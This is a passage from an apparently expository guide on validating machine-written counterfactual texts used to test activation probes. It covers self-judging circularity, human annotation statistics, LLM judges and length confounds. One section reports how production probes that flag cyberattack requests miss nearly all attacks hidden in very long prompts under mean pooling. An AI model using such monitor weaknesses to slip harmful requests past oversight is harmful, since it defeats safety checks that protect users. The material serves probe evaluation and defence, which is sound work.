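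Editing a text's vector and decoding the result could show what a probe's direction corresponds to in words. For example, we could lower a biography's certainty score this way and see which words changed. But this would be a nearly circular test of the probe, because the edit lowers the score before any new text is decoded.

### When the model under test decides which edits failed

iFlip's stopping rule suits its purpose, because explaining why BERT classified a review as positive requires a similar review that BERT classifies as negative. But when testing whether a model recognises a concept, it is circular to use that model's own predictions to judge which rewrites succeeded.

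Suppose researchers test the bridge probe on 1,000 rewrites, all properly hedged. The probe's score falls by 2.5 on the 600 that contain "probably" or "not sure" and doesn't change on the 400 with other hedges, such as "from memory", so the average fall is 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5. If the researchers treat every rewrite whose score didn't fall as a failed hedge and discard it, they lose the best evidence that the probe responds to particular phrases. The average fall rises to 2.5, and the probe appears to work every time.

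Filtering by the model's answers instead of the probe's score has the same flaw, though less obviously. If the model fails to detect the doubt in "The bridge opened in 1932, from memory", the doubt may be missing from both its answer and its activations. The filter would then tend to remove the texts on which the probe fails.

The filter can also accept texts that it should reject. If a rewrite flips the model's label without changing the concept, the filter counts it as a success. Retrying until the label flips will produce some of these false successes along with real ones.

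The obvious remedy is to have someone or something other than the model under test judge whether the concept changed, which the next section covers. Keeping the rejected texts and reporting the readout with and without them also helps. In this example, the average would be 1.5 with them and 2.5 without them, so readers would know that the filter had added one point.

### Models that rewrite texts for their own decisions

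The evaluation is most circular when one model makes a decision, writes the counterfactual and then judges it. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested this setup with seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets. Each model labelled a text or answered a problem, revised the text so that its answer would change to a given target, and then answered the revised version.

On film reviews, six of the seven models gave the target label to at least 84% of their own rewrites, and the seventh did so for 42%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the range was 0% to 13%. In one problem, the contents of a box weighed 16 pounds, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had to change the problem so that the answer was 25. It raised the first weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22, and then answered 26. The edit and the answer were both wrong, but together they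 count as only one failure in the validity score. The models also had to answer without showing their working, so some of the low scores probably reflect bad arithmetic rather than bad rewriting.

Those figures come from giving each model its rewrite in a fresh conversation. When the earlier conversation, including the target answer, stayed in the context window, Mistral-Small-24B's validity on the maths problems rose from 0% to 86% with the same rewrites. On film reviews, keeping the earlier conversation could lower validity instead, and one model's fell from 92% to 54%. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) therefore treats a fresh context window as essential for checking whether a rewrite flips the model's answer.

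For many combinations of model and dataset, the valid and invalid rewrites also differed in average length. Keeping only the valid ones would therefore change the sample's average length and could introduce a confound.

It is less clear whether larger models do better. In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' table of results, the larger Llama model beat the smaller one on all six datasets, while the results for Mistral and Gemma were mixed. These results don't support their statement that smaller models tend to produce more valid rewrites. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models' edits more often changed the models' own decisions.

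The same study found that guiding a model by the reasons for its decision produced smaller, more human-looking edits that were less likely to change the decision. These qualities are therefore weak evidence that an edit worked. In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' experiments, a similar prompt raised Mistral-Small-24B's validity on maths from 0% to 72% but cut the larger Llama's from 90% to 47% on hypothetical decisions about loans and medical treatment.

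One reason not to use the model under test as the rewriter is that if it recognises only some hedges, it will probably write mostly those, and its probe will rarely be tested on the others.

### Filters that look only at the text

A filter avoids the circularity if its rules don't depend on the readout or the model under test. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used such rules to test CHORD, a score that is computed from a language model's activations and should respond to incoherent writing. The test started with 500 passages of at least four sentences. A program picked one, two or three sentences from each passage, the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B rewrote each one separately, and the program copied back all the others unchanged. Qwen could therefore introduce errors only in the sentences it received.

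The rewriter made four kinds of damaging edit: contradictions, reversed causes and effects, broken transitions and changes of topic. It also made *benign control* edits, which paraphrased sentences while keeping their claims, names, numbers and stance. The controls followed the same schedule of one to three sentences, so the damaged and benign texts had similar amounts of editing.

Liu and colleagues discarded a text if

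- the rewriter had returned the sentence unchanged, or nearly so
- the output was cut off or much shorter than the input
- the passage lacked something that the edit required, such as a cause and effect to reverse
- the edit was a contradiction and the sentence it contradicted had not survived.

They then checked that each condition had kept a similar number of texts. Some sentences are harder to edit than others, so if hedging failed more often than paraphrasing, the remaining hedged texts would come from a different mix of originals and the comparison would be unfair. For the bridge probe, the simplest fix is to keep an original only if both its hedged rewrite and its benign control survive filtering.

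These rules can't establish that an edit changed the meaning as intended. Liu and colleagues' example of a reversed cause and effect changes "You may opt out at any time" to "You may opt in at any time". Neither sentence contains a cause or an effect, so the rules probably missed some failed edits.

As with the bias benchmarks in the first section, the response to harmless paraphrase is the baseline. MAUVE, an existing measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, scored 27.6 for contradictions when it used features from GPT-2. The units are standard deviations above the typical difference between two samples of human text, so this looks like an excellent result, until we see that harmless paraphrases scored 27.3. CHORD gave 84.3 for contradictions and 6.0 for paraphrases. A control for the bridge sentence might be "The bridge first opened in 1932", which adds one word and sounds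 just as sure. (How to use controls in an estimate is the subject of the section on separating the concept's effect from the rewriter's.)

A Qwen model made the original edits, and CHORD takes its activations from another Qwen model, which might simply be responding to Qwen's style. Liu and colleagues therefore had Mistral-Small-24B redo the edits. CHORD distinguished 11 of the 12 damaging conditions from the benign control with Mistral's edits and 10 with Qwen's, so the shared model family doesn't explain the result.

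### How many texts a probe needs

The makers of a probe may also use generated texts to train it. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, studied how many that takes for three concepts: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a chatbot's reply could harm someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of them at a time, mainly using activations from Gemma-3-27B-IT, and measured the AUROC on 14 separate test sets. The curve fitted to the results was

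A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

where *A(n)* is the AUROC after training on *n* texts, *L* is where the curve starts, *U* is the level it approaches and *k* sets how steep it is. The *half-gain size*, *m*, is the number of texts that delivers half of the total improvement. Its median was 22 for the high-stakes and harm probes and 164 for the instruction probes.

The concept and the test set accounted for 42–45% of the variation in half-gain size (on a log scale). The generator, the model being probed and the amount of detail in the prompt together accounted for less than 10%.

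When the training and test texts were the same kind of conversation, instruction-following wasn't much harder to learn than the other two concepts. Its half-gain size was about 11, compared with about 7 for the others. The concepts differed mainly in how well a probe trained on one kind of conversation worked on the other kinds. The AUROC on those other kinds was 0.98 for high-stakes situations, 0.86 for harm and 0.80 for instruction-following. A mixed training set therefore needed about five times as many texts as one that matched the test texts for instruction-following, about twice as many for harm, and hardly any more for high-stakes situations.

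Checkervarty turns this into a rough formula for the multiplier *R*:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

*K* is the number of kinds of text, and *T* is the AUROC when a probe trained on one kind is tested on the others. *R* is 1 when *T* is 1, because a probe trained on any one kind works on the others, and *R* equals *K* when *T* is 0.5, because the probe does no better than chance on them. The formula came within a factor of two of the measured value for 12 of 14 test sets with real texts, but for only 8 of 13 with generated ones. The formula comes from a single author, and the ranking of concepts is based on only three concepts.

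Generating more texts doesn't make up for poor quality. Probes trained on real conversations of the right kind reached an AUROC of 0.99–1.00, while those trained on generated ones levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96. Filtering the generated texts by wording and shape made no difference, but describing the expected kinds of conversation in the prompt raised the instruction probes' AUROC by 0.14 to 0.18 with three of the four generators.

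For the certainty probe, the kinds could be the types of hedge in the rewriting instruction. Suppose there are five types, and a probe trained on one type reaches an average AUROC of 0.75 on the others. Then *R* is 1 + 2 × 4 × 0.25 = 3, so a mixed set would need about three times as many texts as a set with one type. An AUROC of 0.75 would also suggest that a probe trained only on "probably" and similar words would miss much of the doubt that people express in other ways.

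## Checking the texts against human judgement

A filter that checks only the text can remove a truncated sentence, but it takes a person to judge whether the speaker now sounds less sure. Few projects can pay people to read ten thousand pairs, so people usually rate a random sample instead. How informative the sample is depends on the questions they answer.

### Three separate questions

"Is this a good rewrite?" is too vague, because a rewrite can fail in unrelated ways. Here are four rewrites of "The bridge opened in 1932" from the invented example, with the answers that a careful reader might give:

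| Rewrite | Does the speaker sound less sure? | Did anything else change? | Does it read naturally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge probably opened in 1932" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The bridge opened around 1932" | No | Yes, the date is vaguer | Yes |
| "The bridge probably opened in 1923" | Yes | Yes, the date is different | Yes |
| "The bridge it opened probably 1932" | Yes | No | No |

The three bad rewrites affect the experiment differently, which a single pass-or-fail mark would hide. An edit that leaves certainty unchanged usually makes the concept's effect look smaller. A changed date could move the readout in either direction. Clumsy wording matters if the readout responds to fluency, which nobody knows in advance.

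Annotators can judge certainty best when they see one text at a time. They can rate how sure each speaker sounds from 1 to 5, with originals and rewrites shuffled together. If they see both versions side by side, the added "probably" stands out and they can guess what result the researchers want. They do need both versions to check for other changes, such as an altered date, so that question should come afterwards.

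Annotators shouldn't know which text is the original or which result the researchers expect. Removing the labels isn't enough if every sentence that expresses doubt is a rewrite, because annotators will soon notice the pattern. The sample should therefore include control rewrites that add no doubt, such as "The bridge first opened in 1932", and originals that express doubt, paired with confident rewrites.

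It's also wise to hide the rewriter's explanations of its edits from annotators. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions, first from its answer to a related question and then with its explanation as well. The explanations raised average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. An annotator who reads "I added 'probably' to express doubt" might likewise become more confident in their verdict without being more accurate.

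Human judges can disagree even on a narrow question. Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, asked eight people to rank three machine-edited versions of each film review by grammar alone. When two people compared the same two versions, they agreed 75.4% of the time.

### What a pass rate of 90% is worth

Suppose annotators check 200 randomly chosen bridge-style pairs and find that the speaker sounds less sure in 180 of them. The pass rate is 90%, but another 200 pairs would give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the rate among all the pairs:

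(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With *p* = 0.9, *n* = 200 and *z* = 1.96, the 95% interval is 85.1% to 93.4%. The Wilson formula can't give an upper limit above 100%, whereas the simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), can when nearly every pair passes.

We can now work out how much the failures matter. Suppose that a successful hedge lowers the probe's score by 1.0 and a failed one leaves both the certainty and the score unchanged. The average fall over all pairs is then

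0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

Dividing the measured 0.9 by the pass rate recovers the true effect of 1.0. Using the two ends of the pass rate's Wilson interval instead gives corrected effects of 0.96 and 1.06, so the uncertainty about the pass rate hardly matters here.

The correction assumes that failed edits don't change the readout. If each failed edit added words, and the extra length lowered the score by 0.5, the average fall would be 0.95. Dividing by 0.9 would give 1.06, which is too high. In an invariance test, a failed edit, such as a paraphrase that accidentally adds doubt, will instead make a sound probe look unstable.

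### Agreement between annotators

Suppose two annotators agree on 90% of pairs, and each accepts 85% of them. Most of that agreement would occur even if they accepted pairs at random, because both would accept a pair with probability 0.85² and both would reject it with probability 0.15². Chance agreement is therefore 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 74.5%. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the annotators covered:

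κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61

Out of 200 pairs, both annotators accept 160, both reject 20, and they split on the other 20. They agree on 90% of all pairs, but on only half of the 40 that at least one of them rejects. Since the purpose of the check is to find bad pairs, the 90% figure makes the annotators look more reliable than they are.

The gap between raw agreement and kappa widens as failures become rarer. If two annotators each accept 95% of pairs and still agree on 90%, kappa is −0.05. In a sample of 200 pairs, each annotator would reject ten, with no overlap between their rejections.

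A low kappa may mean that the annotators were careless, the instructions were unclear, or the concept itself is vague. For example, some readers take "The bridge opened in 1932, as far as I know" to express doubt, while others see only a polite qualification. If annotators still disagree after discussing such pairs, reporting them separately makes sense, since it would be odd to fault a probe for a middling score on a sentence that divides human readers.

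### LIBERTy's human check

Toker and colleagues ran a fairly large check of this kind on LIBERTy, their benchmark of texts generated from causal graphs. Its three datasets are personnel interviews with nurses, forum posts about medical symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants. Each graph has at least eight concepts, and average text length ranges from 311 to 351 words across the datasets.

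The nurse interviews show how a change to one concept spreads through the graph. The equation for a nurse's department is

D = round(0.5G + 0.4R + 0.4 + ε), kept between 0 and 3

*G* is 1 for men and 0 for women, *R* is a code for race (0 for African American), and *ε* is random noise. A *D* of 1 means intensive care and 2 means psychiatry. For example, if the nurse is an African American man with a noise value of 0.8, the sum is 1.7, which rounds to 2, so he works in psychiatry. If we change the gender and keep the noise, the sum is 1.2 and the nurse moves to intensive care. One of the pairs that Toker and colleagues print has exactly these two changes.

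GPT-4o writes both interviews with the same persona, a set of three "fun facts" about the nurse that Gemini-1.5-Pro wrote in advance. But the persona can change, because GPT-4o is instructed to rewrite any fact that conflicts with the nurse's details.

Thirteen annotators, all graduates with fluent English, rated 349 single texts on five questions and 312 pairs on one, for a total of 2,057 ratings. For each pair, they judged how plausible it was that the same person had written the second text in a parallel world where the concept had a different value.

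| | Average | Nurse interviews | Symptom posts | Personal statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept values stated or inferable | 94.2% | 97.9% | 100% | 84.7% |
| Coherence (out of 5) | 4.79 | 4.75 | 4.88 | 4.75 |
| Fluency | 4.85 | 4.72 | 4.90 | 4.92 |
| Relevance to the task | 4.77 | 4.80 | 4.68 | 4.83 |
| Logical consistency | 4.92 | 4.92 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Plausibility of the pair | 4.44 | 4.63 | 4.62 | 4.07 |
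| Agreement on concept values | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Average gap between annotators on the 5-point questions | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.62 |

The texts read well. The main weakness is in the personal statements, where readers couldn't find about 15% of the concept values. Toker and colleagues think this is probably because the dataset involves socially sensitive concepts, which GPT-4o's filters treat more strictly.

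The agreement of 0.91 needs some care. Toker and colleagues describe it in their text as an average over all the questions, but the caption of their table limits it to the question about concept values. If it is a raw percentage, it's also less impressive than it looks. Two people who each marked 94.2% of the values as present, at random, would agree 89% of the time. (The agreement and the percentages must come from different counts, because annotators who found every value in the symptom posts can't have disagreed about any of them.)

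None of the six questions was about changes other than the intended one, so the ratings can't establish Toker and colleagues' conclusion that annotators saw the pairs as "differing in only one concept". The pair in the nurse example differs in more than one, because the department also changes by design.

### Whether the benchmark needed the check

Toker and colleagues argue that human ratings show the texts to be realistic but aren't necessary for the benchmark to be faithful. This is right for LIBERTy's own purpose, which is to test methods that estimate how a model's output changes when a concept takes a new value in a causal model that includes GPT-4o. If GPT-4o leaves an applicant's race out of both versions of a statement, the true effect of changing the race is zero, and a good explanation method should report that.

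A probe test needs a stricter standard. The bridge probe is claimed to track the certainty expressed in the text, which may differ from the certainty the rewriter was asked to express. If the rewriter ignores a request for doubt, a perfect probe's reading won't change, and without human ratings we would count that against the probe. Medical trials similarly distinguish the effect of prescribing a drug from the effect of taking it.

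### Human-written and machine-written counterfactuals

In CEBaB (2022), an older benchmark, human annotators wrote the counterfactuals. According to Toker and colleagues, they edited short restaurant reviews to change one of four concepts. The difference between a model's outputs on the original and edited reviews served as the reference for judging explanation methods. Gat and colleagues found that counterfactuals written by a language model gave the best estimates on CEBaB, ahead of *matching*, which searches existing texts for one with the new concept value that is otherwise similar.

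On LIBERTy the ranking reversed, and the best matching method beat counterfactuals written by Gemini-1.5-Pro. Its average distance from the reference effect was 0.34, compared with 0.55 for the counterfactuals, where 0 is perfect. It also identified the larger of two effects more reliably, scoring 0.74 compared with 0.49, where 1 is perfect.

Toker and colleagues' explanation is that people and language models both make the smallest edit that changes the concept. A good score on CEBaB would then mean that a model edits as people do, which doesn't guarantee that its edits measure the concept's effect correctly. This is a reasonable worry about total effects, because a person editing a nurse's gender has no reason to also change the nurse's department.

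Still, LIBERTy gave matching an advantage. Its candidate texts came from the same equations and the same writer as the reference texts, whereas Gemini had no access to those equations. The choice of prompt may have put Gemini at a slight further disadvantage. In a trial on the personal statements, telling Gemini to hold every other concept fixed gave scores of 0.54 and 0.58. The prompt that Toker and colleagues chose for the main experiments, and call the best of the four they tried, scored 0.57 and 0.54. The comparison also included no human-written edits, so it can't show that machine-written edits are worse than human ones.

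The small edits that CEBaB's annotators made are closer to what we want for the certainty probe, where the aim is to change only how sure the speaker sounds in a sentence. Both people and language models can attempt that without knowing any hidden equations.

### When the judge is a language model

Many researchers save annotators' time by having a language model do the rating. *Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* used Llama 3 70B to rewrite executives' speeches, for example to make the speaker sound more confident. A second instance of Llama 3 70B judged whether each edit had worked, answering "yes", "no" or "I am unable to determine", and the study kept only the texts that received a "yes". The paper presents using the same model for both tasks as a strength, on the grounds that the writer and judge then represent meaning consistently.

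This consistency can hide errors. Suppose the model wrongly treats "The bridge opened around 1932" as an expression of doubt. It will then produce such sentences when rewriting and approve them when judging. A "yes" also required the change to be "clear and evident", which favours heavy-handed edits over subtle ones.

The earnings-call study illustrates the risk but doesn't measure it. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides figures for the same model. The study compared 15 judge models with 90 native English speakers. Five Llama and Qwen models had rewritten news stories, film reviews and pairs of sentences to change each text's correct label. At least two participants labelled each rewrite, and agreement between them had a kappa of 0.55. Wang and colleagues then compared the share of labels that had changed according to the participants with the share according to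 each judge model.

For one set of film reviews that Llama 3 70B had rewritten, the shares were:

| Who judged the rewrites | Share with a changed label |
|---|---|
| People | 42.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 85.6% |
| Phi-4 | 84.6% |
| Mistral-Large | 73.6% |

(The judges' shares come from the differences that Wang and colleagues report. They say that they subtracted the human share from the judge's, but this would put some judges above 100% and others below zero, so the subtraction must run the other way.)

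Llama approved twice as many of its own rewrites as people did. But Phi-4, from a different family, was nearly as lenient, so most of the error here isn't specific to Llama. Using a judge from a different family removes one source of shared error but may leave many others. On the sentence pairs, Llama was stricter than people, who found a changed label in every sampled rewrite, while Llama found one in 83.6% of its own. A fixed correction for leniency would therefore make some results worse.

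Wang and colleagues also counted how often each type of judge came closest to the human share and how often it came furthest away. Independent models without extra training on the dataset did best, with 2.17 closest results for every furthest one. Judges that shared the writer's architecture but had learned from a third model's outputs had a ratio of 0.83. Independent classifiers trained on the dataset did worst, at 0.54, although they were generally the most accurate on the original texts. Both results are possible because a classifier can do well on ordinary film reviews by relying on patterns of wording that an edit disrupts.

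Even the best judge differed from people by 22.78% on average. Some of this is sampling noise, since each human share comes from only 45 texts. A share of 64%, for instance, has a Wilson interval of about 50% to 77%. But comparing overall shares can also overstate how well a judge agrees with people, because both could accept 64% of the rewrites and disagree about which ones.

Hong and Roth did compare individual answers, though their task was to predict GPT-4's answers rather than to check edits. GPT-3.5, the weaker of their two judges, made the same yes/no predictions as people 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them, when random guessing would give about 50%. The stronger judge, GPT-4.1, was no closer to people, averaging about 57% across the question types. Agreement also depended heavily on the type of question. Without explanations, GPT-3.5 matched people on 77.6%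 of the questions that only added background facts, but on 34.7% of those that introduced an imaginary condition ("If there were no king of France but a president instead...").

All of these judges are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may well do better. However, their developers' benchmark scores won't show whether they do, for the same reason that accuracy on ordinary film reviews didn't.

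### When a judge can replace people

A language model can reasonably replace most of the annotators if it has given the same answers as people to the same question on a random sample of the pairs being checked. Agreement on film reviews is weak evidence of agreement on hedged statements about bridges. The judge model should come from a different family than both the rewriter and the model under test. If it misses the same hedges as the model under test, it will discard the pairs on which the probe fails, much as filtering by label flips does.

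People don't agree perfectly with one another, so a judge shouldn't be expected to agree perfectly with them. In the alternative annotator test, which Calderon and colleagues proposed in 2025, researchers leave out one annotator at a time and check whether that annotator or the judge agrees better with the rest. For example, if the annotator agrees with the others on 88% of pairs and the judge agrees with them on 90%, the judge wins that round. A judge that wins at least half the rounds passes. The comparison includes a small margin in the judge's favour because the judge costs much less than a human annotator.

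Agreement should also be reported separately for each type of hedge. A judge that is right about 97% of the sentences with "probably" and 60% of those with "from memory" may still have a high average if most sentences contain "probably", but it would be too unreliable to test whether the probe detects the rarer hedges.

### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

A judge doesn't have to replace people entirely. If people rate a random sample of the texts that the judge has rated, the sample shows how far off the judge is, and we can adjust its overall result by that amount. *Prediction-powered inference* is the statistical name for this approach. For a pass rate, the estimate is

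estimate = (judge's pass rate on all pairs) + (people's pass rate on the sample − judge's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose a judge accepts 94% of 10,000 hedged pairs. People rate 200 of them and accept 180, or 90%, while the judge accepts 190 of the same 200, or 95%. The judge's pass rate on these 200 is five points too high, so the corrected pass rate for all 10,000 is 94 − 5 = 89%.

The less often the judge disagrees with people about individual pairs, the more its 10,000 ratings improve the precision of the estimate. Suppose they disagree on 14 of the 200 pairs that people rated, with only the judge accepting 12 of them and only the people accepting the other two. The corrected estimate then has a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points, compared with about 4.2 for the human sample alone. To get the same improvement without the judge, people would have to rate about 62 more pairs,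 for a total of 262.

With 20 disagreements instead of 14 and the same net bias, the margin would be about 4.4 points, wider than it would be without the judge. Some versions of the method avoid this by giving a poor judge less weight. Most pairs pass, so people's ratings vary little from pair to pair and a judge has to be very accurate to help. A judge would be more useful for a rewriter that failed half the time.

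The same correction can improve the estimate of the probe's response. We can measure the change in probe score for every pair, but we don't reliably know which pairs are valid. To account for this, we multiply each pair's change by 1 if the pair is valid and 0 if it isn't, and estimate the average of these products with the formula above. Dividing that average by the corrected pass rate gives the average change among valid pairs.

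These checks don't work if researchers choose the texts for human rating by convenience. If people rate only the doubtful cases, or only the first texts generated, the judge's error on that sample won't match its error on the rest.

### What human readers can't check

Annotators read one pair at a time, so they can miss a difference that is harmless in each pair but recurs across the whole set. One example is the word "real" in the deployment prompts that Heidari and colleagues used. A simple word count finds such patterns more reliably than a careful reader.

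Readers also can't tell how probable a text is to the model under test, though they can say whether it sounds natural. Pope and Fern measured both naturalness and probability for three methods of editing film reviews. To measure probability, they used GPT-2's *perplexity*, which is lower the better a model predicts a text.

| Editing method | GPT-2 perplexity | Average human rank for grammar (1 is best) |
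|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | 98.9 | 1.54 |
| BERT-Attack | 120 | 1.68 |
| HotFlip | 129 | 2.50 |

The methods are in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them differ. Human readers judged BERT-Attack's edits almost as good as those of CLOSS, the method Pope and Fern proposed, but by GPT-2 perplexity they were much closer to HotFlip's. The comparison is loose because the perplexities cover more reviews than people ranked, and grammar is only part of what makes a text predictable.

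Familiarity is harder still to judge by reading. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge probably opened in 1932" are both good English. But the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, so the model's training data may contain something close to the confident version thousands of times and the hedged one hardly ever. If the probe responds to that difference, the pair will pass every question in the annotation task and still give a misleading result. Computing each text's perplexity under the model being tested shows whether one version is more familiar. The section on fluency and likelihood does this, including for a persona dataset that people had already reviewed.

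## Length and word frequency

Length and word frequency are the easiest rival explanations to check because a program can measure both without running the model under test. LLMs often change both when they rewrite a text. How much a change in length matters depends on how the researchers combine many activations into one readout.

### Four ways of combining tokens

A linear probe can give every token its own score, *sᵢ = w · hᵢ + b*. For a text of *n* tokens, researchers usually combine the scores, or *pool* them, in one of four ways:

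- sum: *s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ*
- mean: the sum divided by *n*
- maximum: the largest *sᵢ*
- last token: *sₙ* alone

The sum depends on length most directly. In the invented bridge example, suppose the average token scores −0.1. Six extra tokens with that average would lower the sum by 0.6, even if none expressed doubt. If the average were +0.1, they would raise it by 0.6.

Taking the mean removes this drift but dilutes any signal concentrated in a few tokens. If ordinary tokens score 2 and "probably" scores −4, one "probably" lowers the mean from 2 to 1.0 in a six-token sentence but only to 1.9 in a sixty-token one, even though the hedge is just as strong in both.

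The maximum has the opposite problem, because each extra token is another chance for a high score. If each token of a neutral text independently has a 1% chance of crossing some threshold, the chance that at least one of n tokens crosses it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 18.2% for 20 tokens and 45.3% for 60.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) ran into both problems with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They set each probe's threshold on short prompts, then tested the probe on short prompts and very long ones, in which a request sits before, after or among large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

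| Probe | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Sum of 20 learned maxima | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |

The first two rows show the same kind of linear probe, trained the same way but with scores pooled differently. The mean probe missed nearly every long attack, while the moving-average probe caught nearly all of them but gave far more false alarms.

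The 1% calculation gives the direction of the effect but not its size. If tokens were independent, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would cross almost any threshold, yet another probe that relies on maxima gave false alarms on only 1.85% of the long prompts. The rate can be this low because neighbouring tokens have similar scores, and because training can make high scores on harmless text very rare.

"Max pooling" can also mean taking the maximum of each activation dimension separately across the text before applying the probe, as in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026). These maxima can't decrease as the text gets longer, but some of the probe's weights are negative, so the score can rise or fall.

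Reading only the last token means using one activation however long the text is, but that activation still contains information about length. *LARFT* (2026) reports predicting the length of a finished response from the activation at its last token, with high accuracy from about the second layer onwards. If the hedged texts in a probe's training set are mostly longer than the confident ones, the probe could use this information to separate them. The last token itself also changes, from "1932" or part of it in the confident bridge sentence to "sure" in the original hedged version.

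We also can't test for a length effect just by switching the pooling rule on a fitted probe. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted directions for truthfulness and sentiment at the last token, then scored every token and kept the maximum. The AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.10 in all six combinations of concept and model. They attribute this to a poor fit between the direction and the other tokens, not to a general weakness of maximum pooling. When they refitted the directions for mean pooling, the AUROC changed by less than 0.02 in either direction.

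### Common and rare words

Word frequency affects a text's length in tokens. Tokenisers keep most common words whole and split many rare ones, so replacing "probably" with "conceivably" may add a token or two without adding a word. The relevant length for a readout is therefore the token count under the tested model's tokeniser.

Models may also represent common and rare material differently. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied factual relations, such as which instrument a musician plays. For each relation, they fitted a linear map from the model's vector for the subject (Miles Davis) to the vector from which it predicts the object (trumpet). They scored each map by how often using it to edit the subject's vector made the model give another subject's answer. They then counted how often each subject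 and object appeared together in the training data of three models.

The maps' scores had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subjects and objects appeared together, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. Relations nearly always had a map that scored above 0.9 once their subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B's training data. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. It held both early and late in training, which makes it less likely that the maps simply improve as the model does.

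These are correlations across about two dozen relations, and Merullo and colleagues did not change the training data to see whether the maps changed with it. Facts about musicians are also very different from a speaker's tone, so the findings may not carry over. In one of the exceptions, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples, but the linear map scored only 44%. These stars and constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average, so a linear readout can fail on rare material that the model handles well.

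In the bridge experiment, pairing cancels out the effect of a bridge's fame, unless fame also changes how strongly the probe responds to a hedge. We can check this by reporting the hedge's effect separately for famous and obscure bridges.

### The words that rewriters prefer

LLMs overuse certain words when they rewrite text, so word frequency rarely stays fixed unless it is controlled. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, tracked word use in more than 15 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024. Certain style words abruptly became more common after LLMs arrived, and from this excess they estimate that at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts were processed with an LLM. *Delving Into PubMed Records* lists "commendable", "meticulous", "intricate" and "realm" among such words identified by earlier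 studies.

Language models also replace a lot of vocabulary when they revise existing text, which is closer to what a rewriter does. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) measured how much revision changed an essay's word frequencies, on a scale where 0 means no change. Human revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3, while those by a Claude Haiku model averaged 0.476. Language models also used more nouns and adjectives and fewer pronouns.

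Other findings depend on the task or the measure. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), human peer reviews averaged 155 words, and those by 12 language models averaged between 194 and 516. The models' type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total, was 0.57 to 0.70, compared with 0.73 for people. This ratio falls as any text gets longer, because words like "the" recur, so the models' lower ratios may partly reflect their longer reviews rather than the more repetitive language the paper describes. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) also found less varied vocabulary, as well as longer words, in machine-written text. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), however, abstracts rewritten by a model shared less vocabulary with one another than human-written ones did.

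*Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) cites earlier research in which people used more epistemic constructions (phrases such as "I think" that mark how sure a writer is) than language models did. This matters for the certainty probe because a rewriter asked only to paraphrase "I think the bridge opened in 1932" might drop the "I think" and make the speaker sound surer. I'd treat all of these findings as things to measure, since we can't predict from them what a particular rewriter will do with a particular prompt.

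### Auditing a set of pairs

Such an audit computes each surface measure for all the originals and all the rewrites and expresses the difference in standard deviations. Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, did this before using rewritten essays to test automated graders. Their statistic is *Cohen's d*:

d = (mean of rewrites − mean of originals) / s

where *s* is the pooled standard deviation,

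s = √[((n₀ − 1)s₀² + (n₁ − 1)s₁²) / (n₀ + n₁ − 2)]

Here *n₀* and *s₀* are the number of originals and their standard deviation, and *n₁* and *s₁* are the same for the rewrites.

GPT-4 Turbo corrected errors in essays by learners of English, and also made the language more complex or simpler, working from the corrected text. These are the values of *d* for the 1,100 test essays from the TOEFL exam:

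| Measure | Errors corrected | More complex | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | −0.10 | 0.08 | −1.06 |
| Number of sentences | 0.05 | −0.32 | 0.45 |
| Words per sentence | −0.25 | 0.45 | −1.71 |
| Depth of grammatical nesting | −0.07 | 0.98 | −1.54 |
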